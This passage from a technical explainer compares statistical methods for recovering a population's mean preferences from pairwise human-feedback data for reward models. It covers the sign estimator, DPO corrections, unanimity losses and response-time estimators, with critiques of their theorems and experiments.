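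The starting point n₀ is the number of answers after which the error stays, with probability at least 1 − δ, below a chosen angle of at most 45°. Aouad and colleagues prove that n₀ exists but give no formula for it, so a developer can't use the theorem to calculate how many answers are needed to get within 45° of the mean.

The constants can also depend on dimension, so (d/n)^(1/3) describes the effect of dimension only if K and C₀ stay fixed as d grows. The proof gets its curvature only from pairs whose feature difference has a length of at most r, and r is at most 1. With 2,880 independent standard normal features, the typical feature difference has a length of about 54, and practically none is shorter than 1. Even with the extreme tails cut off to meet the theorem's conditions, C₀ would be so close to zero that the bound would exceed 180° for any dataset one could collect. This is a weakness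 of the proof rather than the estimator, since pairs with long feature differences can also be near-ties.

The condition on people excludes some populations for which the estimator works well. In the population with views on clarity and humour, nobody is close to the mean, so ρ is zero and the theorem does not apply, although the error still shrinks at the cube-root rate. Normally distributed tastes always satisfy the condition. If their standard deviation in every direction equals ‖β̄‖, ρ is 28%. If it is ten times ‖β̄‖, ρ falls to 2.8% and the main term of the bound is 4.6 times as large.

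Farias overstates the novelty of the dimension-dependent rates by describing them as the first of their kind for this estimator. *Optimal Linear Discriminators For The Discrete Choice Model In Growing Dimensions* had already analysed maximum score with a growing number of features, and *Nonregular and Minimax Estimation of Individualized Thresholds in High Dimension* (2019) cites a best possible rate of (s·log(d/s)/n)^(1/3) for vectors with only s non-zero weights, under a condition that corresponds to γ = 1. Theorem 2 adds a derivation of the necessary curvature from assumptions about how people's tastes vary. In the preprint, Aouad and colleagues make the narrower claim that theirs is among the first such guarantees for the mean of a general mixture of logistic-type models. They get a better rate than methods that estimate the whole distribution of tastes because they don't try to learn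 that distribution.

### Smoothing the steps

The cube-root rate comes from counting each answer as either right or wrong. Turning θ slightly either changes whether an answer counts as right or has no effect on it, so the agreement changes in jumps. In 1992 the econometrician Joel Horowitz replaced the jump with a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 over a narrow band around a tie. The band shrinks as the sample grows.

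This improves the rate to n^(−h/(2h+1)), where h measures how smooth the density of the unobserved term is. With h = 1, this is the cube-root rate. With h = 2, the error shrinks like n^(−2/5), so halving it takes 5.7 times as many answers instead of eight times as many. For large h, the rate approaches that of maximum likelihood. Logistic response noise is very smooth, so preference data should be a favourable case if the feature differences are also smoothly distributed.

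In *The ET Interview* (2024), Horowitz says that the smoothed estimator has a normal limiting distribution and that the bootstrap works for it, but that it requires stronger assumptions. The estimator is consistent only if the width of the band keeps shrinking as the sample grows.

### When the biased estimator is still the better one

Maximum likelihood's sampling error is about √(d/n), which is smaller than (d/n)^(1/3) whenever there are more answers than features. But maximum likelihood also has a bias that doesn't shrink as answers are added, so which estimator is better depends on the size of that bias and the amount of data.

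Aouad and colleagues use 2,880 features in their experiment. The table omits all constants, treats the rates as angles in radians, and assumes that bias and sampling error are at right angles, so that their squares add. Under these assumptions, maximum likelihood is better if its squared bias is less than (d/n)^(2/3) − d/n.

| Answers | Sampling error, sign estimator | Sampling error, maximum likelihood | Maximum likelihood is better if its bias is below |
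|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 30° | 22° | 21° |
| 200,000 | 14° | 7° | 12° |

If maximum likelihood has a bias of 13°, as in the example with clarity and humour, it would do better than the sign estimator at 20,000 answers but slightly worse at 200,000. The break-even points are roughly 156,000 answers for that bias, 25,000 for a bias of 20° and 3.8 million for a bias of 5°. The bias is small when annotators mostly agree, so a developer with such annotators could reasonably stay with maximum likelihood even with a large dataset.

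These numbers show the right pattern but could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. With two features and a bias of 13°, the same formula puts the break-even point at about 110 answers, whereas the calculation that included constants gave about 800. If the constants mattered as much with 2,880 features, maximum likelihood would still perform better at a million answers. But a language model's features are strongly correlated, so the effective number of dimensions may be far below 2,880, which would favour the sign estimator.

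### Minimising a loss that has no slope

Reward models are trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss. The sign loss is constant until some answer flips, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gives no direction for adjusting the weights.

Checking every possibility is practical only with very few features. For 1,000 answers, there are 2,000 patterns of predicted winners to check with two features and about 5 × 10²¹ with ten. Exact minimisation is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm avoids such rapid growth in every case. *Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization* treats the exact estimator as computationally infeasible in its high-dimensional experiment and uses a smoothed version and a penalised logistic regression instead.

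Machine learning researchers usually get around this problem with a convex surrogate, a bowl-shaped loss that is easy to minimise and leads to the same classifications. The most common surrogate, the logistic loss, would bring back maximum likelihood and its bias. The usual justification for surrogates also requires a model flexible enough to match the best possible prediction for every pair, which a single utility vector generally can't do when people differ.

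Aouad and colleagues instead replace sign(t) with the smooth curve

2σ(λt) − 1,

and make it steeper during training. They start at λ = 1, multiply λ by 1.02 again and again, and stop at 15. This is Horowitz's idea with a different schedule, since the width of the band is proportional to 1/λ.

The steepness determines where the estimate lies between the two methods. For small λ the curve is close to a straight line, and with independent standard normal features the best direction is that of maximum likelihood. For large λ, only pairs that θ considers near-ties have any influence on its direction, as with the exact sign loss. In the example with clarity and humour, a vector of length one has an asymptotic error of about

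- 13° when λ is close to 0,
- 10.5° when λ is 1,
- 2.4° when λ is 5,
- 0.3° when λ is 15.

A steeper curve also uses fewer of the answers, which increases the sampling error, so stopping early could be better with little data. With a curve of this shape, the steepness that balances the two errors grows only like n^(1/5), or by a factor of about 1.6 for ten times the data. The figure of 15 has no general meaning, because the effective steepness also depends on the length of θ and the scale of the features. The loss is also no longer bowl-shaped, so gradient descent may stop at a local minimum. Starting with a small λ reduces this risk but does not remove it.

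### An experiment with simulated personas

The mean utility is unknown in real datasets, so Aouad and colleagues built a population for which they could compute it. They started from more than 2,500 "digital twins", profiles that Toubia and colleagues assembled from real people's answers to about 500 survey questions. Language models given part of a profile had predicted the person's other answers with about 88% accuracy. Aouad and colleagues chose 200 profiles, half to cover the range of survey answers and half at random from the rest.

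The alternatives were 43,834 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. For every persona and pair, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was given a summary of the persona's survey and asked which answer the persona would find more helpful. The probability the model gave to each answer was recorded, not just its pick. For one pair, about a user whose boss is mean, the probability of preferring the first answer was 0.851 for one persona and 0.5 for another. On average, two personas' probabilities differed by 10 percentage points.

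The experiment then fitted a separate utility vector to each persona's probabilities, using the logistic model and 2,880 features from the last hidden layer of the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. These 200 fitted vectors are the population. Their average is the "true" mean, and they generate the simulated users' answers.

The fitted vectors describe GPT-4o-mini's answers only loosely, though Aouad and colleagues consider the fit good. On pairs held back from the fit, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from GPT-4o-mini's own probabilities is 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 0.69. Choice probabilities of 30% and 70% have about the same divergence from each other (0.082). The loose fit doesn't affect the comparison of the two estimators within the simulation, but it means that the true mean utility is that of 200 artificial people who obey the linear logistic model exactly.

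The experiment was also repeated with larger differences between people's preferences. Judging by the reported coefficients of variation, the factors in the first column multiply the variance of people's utility vectors, so a factor of 4 doubles each person's deviation from the mean. Disagreement is the share of the 43,834 pairs on which the estimate and the true mean favour different answers. All results are averages over 20 runs.

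| Variance of tastes | Angular error, maximum likelihood | Angular error, sign estimator | Disagreement, maximum likelihood | Disagreement, sign estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 63.24° | 41.55° | 11.60% | 8.21% |
| ×4 | 65.89° | 43.36° | 12.58% | 8.92% |
| ×8 | 70.85° | 47.11° | 15.42% | 9.95% |
| ×12 | 74.36° | 49.68° | 18.21% | 11.2% |

The sign estimator is clearly more accurate in every row. At the original level of disagreement, it reduces the angular error by 34% and the share of misjudged pairs by 29%. As disagreement increases, the reduction in misjudged pairs rises to 38% in the last row, but the reduction in angular error stays at 33–34%.

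The October 2025 preprint is inconsistent about some of these figures. Its abstract says disagreement falls from 12% to 8%, while its main text says it falls from roughly 13% to under 8% and calls this a 40% reduction. The figures in the table give a reduction of 29%. The sample size is also unclear. The data description has 4,000 simulated users judging five pairs each, or 20,000 answers, but the text reports the errors of 63° and 41° for a training set of 200,000. If the smaller number is correct, there were only about seven answers per feature rather than about 69, and sampling error would probably be a large part of both angles.

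### What the 41 degrees consist of

If feature differences pointed equally in all directions, an error of 41.55° would misorder 23% of pairs, and one of 63.24° would misorder 35%. The actual shares are about a third of that, so most of the angular error must lie in directions in which this dataset's answers hardly differ. This is reassuring for ranking answers like these, but less so for training, because a language model optimising the reward may start to produce answers that differ in those directions.

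Sampling error could contribute to the remaining 41°. So could asymmetry, since Aouad and colleagues acknowledge that the personas do not satisfy the assumptions of their theory. Training may also have stopped before the smoothed loss reached its minimum. For maximum likelihood, the 63° combines asymptotic bias with sampling error and incomplete training.

Sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the 22° gap between the methods, because maximum likelihood should have less of it than the sign estimator. But the two fits also used different learning rates, 0.01 for the sign estimator and 0.0001 for the logistic fit, each tuned on held-out data. This could matter because gradient descent is slowest in the directions in which the features vary least, and most of the error seems to be in those directions.

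Another reason for caution is that doubling everyone's taste deviation raised the error of maximum likelihood by less than 3°. If disagreement caused most of the 63° error, one would expect a larger increase, unless the bias was already close to its maximum.

Two further runs would help identify the sources of the error. The first would give every persona the mean utility vector, so any remaining error could not come from disagreement. The second would fit the logistic model to the population's exact choice probabilities, which Aouad and colleagues have for every pair, instead of to sampled answers. Any error left after full training would then be the asymptotic bias on this set of pairs.

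### Grouping users by their answers

The same experiment includes a method that, unlike the sign estimator, uses information about which answers came from the same person. It is a form of expectation-maximisation (EM) that sorts users into K unobserved groups. The algorithm assigns each user to the group whose utility vector best fits that user's answers, refits a logistic model within each group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The estimate of the mean is the average of the group vectors, weighted by group size in the preprint's text but equally in its printed algorithm.

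With K = 1, this is ordinary maximum likelihood. Aouad and colleagues report that K = 2 improves on it, but K = 3 and K = 5 do worse than K = 2, and the sign estimator outperforms all of them. They suggest that the larger values of K do worse because smaller groups leave too little data for each fit, or because the algorithm converges to a poor solution.

Five answers per user are also very few for telling which group someone belongs to. Chidambaram and colleagues, who developed another EM method for preference data, show that hidden types are not identifiable if each user gives only one binary comparison. Two or five groups are also a crude description of 200 different personas. People within a group still disagree, so each group's fit has the same kind of bias as the pooled fit. The comparison is evidence against this algorithm with short answer histories, but it provides little evidence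 about what longer histories could achieve.

### Results on human feedback

In the summary of the 2026 ICML version, Aouad and colleagues report that they also tested the sign estimator on real human-feedback datasets. Across these and the simulated populations, the estimator predicted preferences more accurately than the standard method and several methods that model groups of users. The summary gives no figures, so it doesn't resolve the preprint's inconsistencies.

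Higher accuracy on human answers is useful evidence that the method can be trained at a realistic scale, but weak evidence that it finds the mean utility. The sign estimator is designed to agree with as many answers as possible, so it should do well on a test that counts agreements, whether or not tastes are symmetric. In the 70/30 population, with differences in length of about a thousand words, a reward that favours short answers would do badly on an accuracy test, even though it has the same direction as the mean utility.

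## Extra data that remove the need for symmetry

The sign estimator assumes symmetric tastes to compensate for having only one anonymous answer per person. The alternative is to collect more data, such as further answers from the same person, answers from every group, or the time each answer took.

### Two answers from the same person

In the 70/30 population, people choose the longer text 52.6% of the time, as they would if everybody gained 0.104 from the extra thousand words. Asking each person twice distinguishes these two populations. If everybody gained 0.104, people would choose the longer text both times in 0.526² = 27.7% of cases. In the 70/30 population, they do so in 0.7 · 0.731² + 0.3 · 0.047² = 37.5% of cases, because most people give the same answer twice. The excess over 27.7% is the variance of people's choice probabilities.

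Shirali and colleagues use this variance to correct direct preference optimization (DPO). Ordinary DPO assumes that the choice probability is σ(h), where h is the gap in mean utility that the policy implies: γ times the difference between the two answers' values of log(π/π_ref). As in the earlier expansion of the choice probability, the corrected version adds a term for the variance V of people's utility gaps:

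σ(h) + (α/2) · σ″(h) · V.

The constant α sets the strength of the correction. Ordinary DPO has α = 0, and the expansion implies α = 1. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this expression for the observed choices. The expression can fall below zero, so very small values are replaced with a small positive constant before the logarithm is taken.

Anonymous answers can't supply V. Shirali and colleagues prove this for M-estimators, which minimise a sum of losses with one term per answer, because such a sum depends on people's tastes only through the choice probabilities. With two answers per person, they train a second model, J, to predict the chance that one person picks the first alternative in each of two given pairs. They then evaluate J with the same pair in both places. Let J₁ be the predicted chance of picking the first alternative both times, and J₂ the chance of picking the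 first and then the second. J₁ + J₂ is the ordinary choice probability, so J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)² is the variance of people's choice probabilities. Dividing by the squared slope of the logistic curve converts it into a variance of utility gaps:

V ≈ (J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²) / σ′(h)².

This assumes that a person's two answers are independent once their tastes are fixed. If nobody in the data answers the same question twice, it also relies on J to extrapolate from different questions to identical ones.

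Both the expansion and the formula for V drop third-order terms in people's deviations from the mean. The resulting error is small when disagreement is moderate. For example, if half the population has a gap of 2 and the other half a gap of 0, the mean is 1 and 69.0% of answers favour the first alternative. An uncorrected fit to this pair gives 0.80, and the corrected fit with α = 1 gives 1.01.

With gaps of 4 and −2, the mean is still 1, and the observed share is 55.1%. The uncorrected fit gives 0.20, which has the right sign. The corrected expression equals 55.1% at h = −1.39 but not at any positive h, so the corrected estimate has the wrong sign. In the 70/30 population, where the majority prefers the option with the lower mean utility, training that starts from the uncorrected estimate of 0.10 moves to 0.17, further from the true mean of −0.2. The correction reduces the error when disagreement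 is moderate, but it does not make DPO consistent.

Shirali and colleagues tested the correction in a small simulation with 40 prompts and 40 responses arranged in a circle. Three equally common types of people preferred responses offset from the prompt by −10, 0 and 10 respectively. The mean reward was highest near −10 and 10, but ordinary DPO favoured offsets near 0. With α = 1 the corrected policy already favoured −10 and 10, and larger values of α brought it closer to the optimal policy. The expansion doesn't justify an α above 1, so a developer would have to tune α without knowing the mean utility that the correction is meant to recover.

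### Repeated comparisons in one context

Two answers from each person to the same question reveal the mean and variance of people's choice probabilities. With d answers from each person, we can find the first d moments, which are the averages of p, p², ..., pᵈ across people, where p is one person's choice probability. Aiyer and Shao ask how many answers are enough to rank language models by mean utility without assuming anything about how tastes vary.

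In this setting, a context is one user with one task. The platform samples many contexts, picks a pair of models for each, and collects d independent comparisons of that pair. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a user with utility gap g picks the first model with probability σ(κ·g), where κ is known. The repetition budget is the smallest d for which some finite number of contexts gives the correct ranking with high probability, in every population where the mean utilities of any two models differ by at least ε.

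Aiyer and Shao prove that the best possible budget grows like log(1/ε). The lower bound holds because the probability of any sequence of d answers is a polynomial in p of degree at most d, so two populations with the same first d moments of p produce identical data. But the utility gap, log(p/(1 − p))/κ, is not a polynomial, so its average can still differ between them. They construct two such populations whose mean gaps have opposite signs. Each mean gap is as large as the error of the best approximation to the utility gap by a polynomial of degree at most d, and this error is at least of order tanh(κ/4)ᵈ/d. If the error exceeds ε, no algorithm can rank the models reliably, however many contexts it has.

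The constant hidden in the logarithm depends heavily on how strong preferences can be. Ignoring the factor 1/d, each extra answer can cut this unavoidable error by more than half when κ = 2, but halving it takes about 51 extra answers when κ = 10.

The obvious algorithm needs far more repetitions. It estimates the gap in each context by maximum likelihood, restricts the estimate to the possible range from −1 to 1, and averages over contexts. With one answer per context, every estimate is 1 or −1, so the average only counts votes. With more answers, the estimates still have a bias of order 1/√d. If a user's true gap is 1, the estimate can be too low but never too high, so averaging over more contexts doesn't remove the error. Aiyer and Shao show that this algorithm needs a budget of at least order 1/ε².

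A different formula for each context removes most of the bias. If the first model wins W of the d comparisons, the estimate becomes

(H(W) − H(d − W)) / κ, where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0.

Its expected value is the sum of (pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ)/(κ·k) for k from 1 to d. The true gap is the same sum taken to infinity, so the bias comes from the omitted terms and shrinks exponentially in d. The table shows the bias of both estimates for a user with a gap of 1 when κ = 2.

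| Answers per context | Bias of restricted maximum likelihood | Bias of the harmonic formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.24 | −0.62 |
| 10 | −0.14 | −0.06 |
| 40 | −0.08 | −0.0005 |

For the 70/30 population, the harmonic estimate averages +0.05 logistic units with one answer per person and +0.08 with two. It turns negative with eight answers per person and reaches −0.13 with twenty and −0.18 with forty, close to the true value of −0.2.

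Another of their algorithms keeps the restricted estimates but recalibrates them. A context has only d + 1 possible results, and the algorithm assigns each a value so that the average is nearly right for every possible true gap. This also achieves the logarithmic budget, though their bound on the number of contexts is larger than for the harmonic formula.

A fourth algorithm keeps the average number of answers per context bounded, although the maximum still grows like log(1/ε). The first model wins the first k comparisons in a row with probability pᵏ, so a run of k wins provides an unbiased estimate of the k-th term in the sum. The algorithm draws a random stopping point for each context, usually an early one, and divides each term by the probability of reaching it. On average, this division makes up for the terms lost by stopping early. With M models, this algorithm and the harmonic one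 need on the order of M·log(M)/ε² contexts for a fixed chance of failure.

Aiyer and Shao simulated five models. As they reduced the smallest gap in mean utility from 0.06 to 0.002, the random-stopping algorithm still used an average of between 1 and 2.24 answers per context, while the budget of the obvious algorithm rose steeply. They also built a population from 140,000 votes on LM Arena by sorting the prompts into 30 clusters and fitting a logistic model to each. When they reweighted the clusters to make the obvious algorithm's bias as harmful as possible, it again needed many more repetitions, but the reweighting barely affected the other three algorithms. The clusters differ by task rather than by person, and each fit pools everyone who voted on those prompts, so this experiment shows how the algorithms behave under plausible variation between tasks, but not how much individual voters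 disagree.

Independent answers are hard to get in practice. Someone who sees the same two texts ten times will remember their first choice, and their answers will look more consistent than their preferences warrant. Because the alternatives here are models, a platform could generate new texts for each comparison, but it would still need many answers per task from users who now cast fewer than three votes each.

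### One answer from every type

A developer could ask one person of each type instead of asking one person many times. Shirali and colleagues assume that the population consists of K equally common types, that people of the same type have the same utilities, and that a representative of each type judges every pair. Their loss uses only the pairs on which all K representatives agree.

It works because of a property of the logistic function, σ(g)/σ(−g) = eᵍ. If the types have gaps g₁, …, g_K, the odds that a unanimous panel favours the first alternative are

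∏ σ(gᵢ) / ∏ σ(−gᵢ) = exp(g₁ + … + g_K).

The logarithm of the odds is K times the mean gap. So the loss is the ordinary logistic loss with the fitted gap multiplied by K:

- −log σ(K·h) if everyone picks the first alternative,
- −log σ(−K·h) if everyone picks the second,
- 0 if anyone disagrees.

Minimising it gives a consistent estimate of the policy that is optimal for mean utility, without any symmetry. In the example with three summary lengths, the medium summary's utility minus the long summary's is −3, 1 and 1 for the three types. All three types agree on medium 2.5% of the time and on long 6.9% of the time. The log-odds of agreeing on medium rather than long are therefore −1, and dividing by three gives −1/3, the correct difference in mean utility. This ranks long above medium, whereas the pooled fit ranked medium first.

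The panel must contain every type in proportion to its share of the population. If the developer instead asks K randomly chosen people, the chance that all of them pick the first alternative is the choice probability raised to the power K. The loss then gives the same biased estimate as the pooled fit.

Unanimity is also rare when preferences differ. To represent the 70/30 population, a panel needs seven people who like long answers and three who dislike them. When two answers differ in length by a thousand words, all ten people choose the same one in about 1 of 10,000 pairs, so one usable observation requires about 100,000 individual choices.

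Shirali and colleagues prove that when there are more than three types, any consistent loss in a certain class must ignore every pair on which the panel is split. The class contains every loss that adds up one term per pair, where the term depends on the panel's answers and on the pair only through the policy and the reference model.

This follows from the probabilities of the patterns of answers. For given gaps, a pattern's probability is proportional to the exponential of the summed gaps of the types that picked the first alternative. For a loss to be consistent, the slopes of its terms, weighted by these probabilities, must cancel at the mean gap for every set of gaps with that mean. The exponents for the two unanimous patterns are zero and K times the mean, so their slopes can cancel for every such set. The exponent for a split pattern can change when some types' gaps rise and others'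 fall by the same total. No combination of the other patterns' exponentials changes in the same way, so the slope for a split pattern must be zero. This last step also works for two or three types.

Fitting a separate reward model to each type's answers avoids the problem. The developer averages the fitted rewards, relabels the pairs with the average, and runs DPO on the new labels. Each model combines one type's answers across many pairs, so it can learn that type's gaps before the averaging, and the method uses every answer. A loss of the kind in the theorem can't do this because it depends only on a single policy and one panel's answers at a time. The method requires training and storing a model for every type, and having enough answers from each. The developer must also know who belongs to which type, or infer it by clustering, which works poorly with few answers per person. If people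 within a type disagree, that type's model is biased in the same way as a pooled fit.

Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimity loss by fine-tuning Meta's open-weight language model Llama-3-8B on a public dataset of chatbot answers. They replaced the human labels with labels from three simulated types of people, who preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. A reward model trained on labels from random types agreed with the mean reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and the unanimity loss raised this to 93.9%. For DPO, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%.

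The training set for the unanimity loss was built by drawing answers from the three types repeatedly until all three agreed, so every pair had a usable label. The comparison therefore gives both methods the same number of pairs but gives the unanimity loss more answers. For a pair like the medium and long summaries above, agreement takes about 32 answers on average. With real annotators, a fairer test would give the ordinary method those extra answers too.

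### Response times and the drift-diffusion model

The time someone takes to choose carries information about how strongly they feel, and a developer can record it without knowing who answered. Echenique and colleagues use these response times to estimate the mean utility from one anonymous answer per person.

They rely on the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists have used since the 1970s to describe quick choices between two options. A person starts at zero and accumulates noisy evidence. After time t the total is

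v·t + B(t),

where the drift v is the person's utility gap and B(t) is a random walk in continuous time (Brownian motion). When the total reaches b the person picks the first alternative, and when it reaches −b they pick the second. The threshold b measures caution. The probability of picking the first alternative is σ(2bv), so without the times this is the usual logistic model.

An indifferent person takes b² units of time to choose on average, and people with larger utility gaps choose faster. If b is 1/2, v is the utility gap in the usual logistic units. In the 70/30 population, those who gain 1 from long answers then take 0.231 units on average, and those who lose 3 take 0.151. Choices of the longer text come mostly from the slower group, so they take longer on average (0.229) than choices of the shorter text (0.183). Most votes go to the longer text, but the difference in times shows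 that people who prefer the shorter text have stronger preferences.

For any one person, the model makes the time independent of the choice. Their time says how large the gap is and their choice says which way it points. Echenique and colleagues look for a weight w(t) such that multiplying it by the choice z, coded as 1 or −1, gives the person's gap on average. Since the average of z is tanh(bv), the average weight for a person with drift v has to be v/tanh(bv). They show that exactly one smooth function satisfies this for every v:

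w(t) = Σ (cₖ²/t − 1) · exp(−cₖ²/2t) / Σ (−1)ᵏ · cₖ · exp(−cₖ²/2t),

where cₖ = (2k + 1)·b and both sums run over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

With b = 1/2, an answer that takes a fifth of an indifferent person's average time counts as a gap of 8 in favour of the chosen alternative. At two fifths of that time it counts as 3, at the average time as 0.31, and at twice the average as 0.008. These numbers are poor guesses about any one person, but their signed average is an unbiased estimate of the mean gap, whatever the distribution of tastes. For the 70/30 population, if the threshold is known, this estimate is two standard errors below zero after about 1,700 answers to the thousand-word question. The method that used only choices, on pairs that differ by a hundred words, needed about 43,000 answers.

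### Estimating the threshold and the utility vector

The analyst usually doesn't know b, but very fast answers reveal it. In a short enough time, drift hardly matters, and reaching the threshold depends on luck and on how far away it is. Echenique and colleagues compute L(λ), the average of exp(−λt) over all answers, which fast answers dominate when λ is large. As λ grows, −log L(λ)/√(2λ) approaches b. At any finite λ this formula has an error, even if everyone has the same drift. The error shrinks like 1/√λ, and comparing two values of λ cancels its leading part:

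b ≈ (log L(λ) − log L(4λ)) / √(2λ).

The remaining error shrinks like 1/λ. But λ must grow slowly with the number of answers n, or a few answers would determine L(λ). The rule used is λ = (log n)^(3/2), which rises only from 28 to 51 as n goes from ten thousand to a million. This rule depends on the unit of time, so the same finite dataset gives different estimates when times are recorded in seconds rather than minutes.

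The signed average is still consistent when the estimated threshold replaces the true one. For linear utilities, the analyst calculates z·w(t) for every answer and regresses it on the feature difference X by least squares. The expected value of z·w(t) given X is X·β̄, which is linear in X, so the regression recovers both the direction and the length of the mean utility vector. This doesn't require normally distributed features or symmetric tastes, but tastes must still be independent of the pairs people see, and very strong preferences must be rare enough. The proof covers normally distributed tastes but not log-normal ones, whose tail is too heavy.

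The lower bound on distortion therefore applies only to methods that use choices alone. With response times, the distortion is 1.

### How well the estimator performs

In simulations where the model holds exactly, Echenique and colleagues set b to 1.25 and drew people's gaps for a single pair from distributions with a mean of 0.25. When the gaps were spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.75, a logistic fit given the true threshold converged to 0.223, which is 11% too low. The response-time estimator's error kept falling up to the largest sample, a million answers, and giving the estimator the true threshold reduced its error only moderately.

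They found the same pattern with four features and up to ten million answers, for normal, uniform, beta and Laplace distributions of tastes. They measured error as the squared distance between the estimated and true vectors, which counts errors in length as well as direction. The features were independent with equal variance, and so were people's weights on them. Under those conditions, maximum likelihood gets the direction right if features and tastes are both normal. Much of its remaining error in these simulations was therefore probably shrinkage, which a developer can undo by tuning the temperature. A population with unequal variances would have been a harder test for the logistic fit.

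The real data come from an experiment that Amasino and colleagues published in 2019. Participants chose between a smaller amount of money today, from $0.50 to $9.50, and $10 after a delay of between one day and a year. The 98 participants made 13,793 choices, about 141 each, which is enough to fit a logistic model to each person. The average of the 98 fitted vectors served as the target. Echenique and colleagues then sampled up to 5,000 choices, without the participants' identities, and tried to recover the target's direction.

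The pooled logistic fit levelled off at a cosine similarity of 0.993 to 0.994, an angular error of 6.3° to 6.8°. The response-time estimator reached 0.998, or 3.6°, nearly halving the error even though people follow the drift-diffusion model only approximately. But the experiment used only two features, the pooled fit was already fairly accurate, and the target assumes that everyone has the same response noise. Echenique and colleagues say the experiment does not establish identification.

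### Unequal caution, reading time and missing data

If thresholds differ between people, the estimated threshold converges to the lowest one. This can cause a large error because the weight falls steeply with time. For example, if half the population has a threshold of 1/2 and the other half a threshold of 1, applying the weight for 1/2 to everyone counts the cautious half's weak preferences at only about 11% of their true size. The logistic fit has the opposite error. It gives the cautious half about double weight on near-ties, because cautious people answer more consistently. If caution is unrelated to tastes, either error changes only the length of the estimate. But if, for instance, older annotators are both more careful and fonder of formal prose, the response-time estimate will largely miss their taste for it.

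Reading time is a bigger obstacle for language models. The basic model assumes that response time is measured from when the person begins to weigh the alternatives. If everyone first spends the same fixed time reading, the threshold estimate above grows without limit as λ rises. Echenique and colleagues fix this by combining L at λ, 4λ and 9λ, which gives consistent estimates of both the threshold and the reading time. They subtract the estimated reading time from every response time and discard answers whose remaining time is close to zero.

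But chatbot answers vary in length and people read at different speeds. Echenique and colleagues leave random reading times to future work, and suggest adding a feature to the drift for pairs that are harder to read. This is doubtful, because any term in the drift pushes the choice toward one alternative, whereas a long pair of texts can slow people down without favouring either. Subtracting the wrong reading time can also distort the weight. With b = 1/2, estimating a deliberation time of 0.1 as 0.05 raises the weight from 3 to 8.

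Careless clicks cause a similar problem. An answer given in a fiftieth of the average time an indifferent person takes counts as a gap of 98. Random clicks cancel on average if they fall equally on both sides, but they add a lot of noise and lower the estimated threshold. An interruption does less harm because a very slow answer gets almost no weight.

Standard preference datasets don't yet record response times, so nobody can apply the estimator to them. Echenique and colleagues argue that logging the times would cost almost nothing. But a platform would probably need more than one timestamp per answer to separate reading time from deciding time. For example, it could record when the annotator reports having read both texts, and only then show the answer buttons.

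### Data, assumptions and guarantees

All the methods in the table assume logistic response noise on a common scale. For response times, this means assuming a common threshold.

| Data needed | Further assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers from each person (Shirali and colleagues) | Answers independent given tastes; moderate disagreement | A closer approximation to the choice probability, but no consistency |
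| About log(1/ε) comparisons of the same two models in each context (Aiyer and Shao) | Independent repetitions; bounded utilities; known κ | Correct ranking by mean utility, with high probability, if mean utilities differ by at least ε |
| One answer from every type on every pair (Shirali and colleagues) | Finitely many types, equally common and each internally uniform | Consistent for the best policy, but uses only unanimous pairs |
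| Many answers labelled by type, with a reward model for each (Shirali and colleagues) | Known types, each internally uniform | Consistent and uses every answer, at the cost of one model per type |
| One anonymous answer per person, with its response time (Echenique and colleagues) | Drift-diffusion model; no reading time, or the same for everyone; tastes independent of pairs and without heavy tails | Consistent for the direction and length of the mean utility vector |
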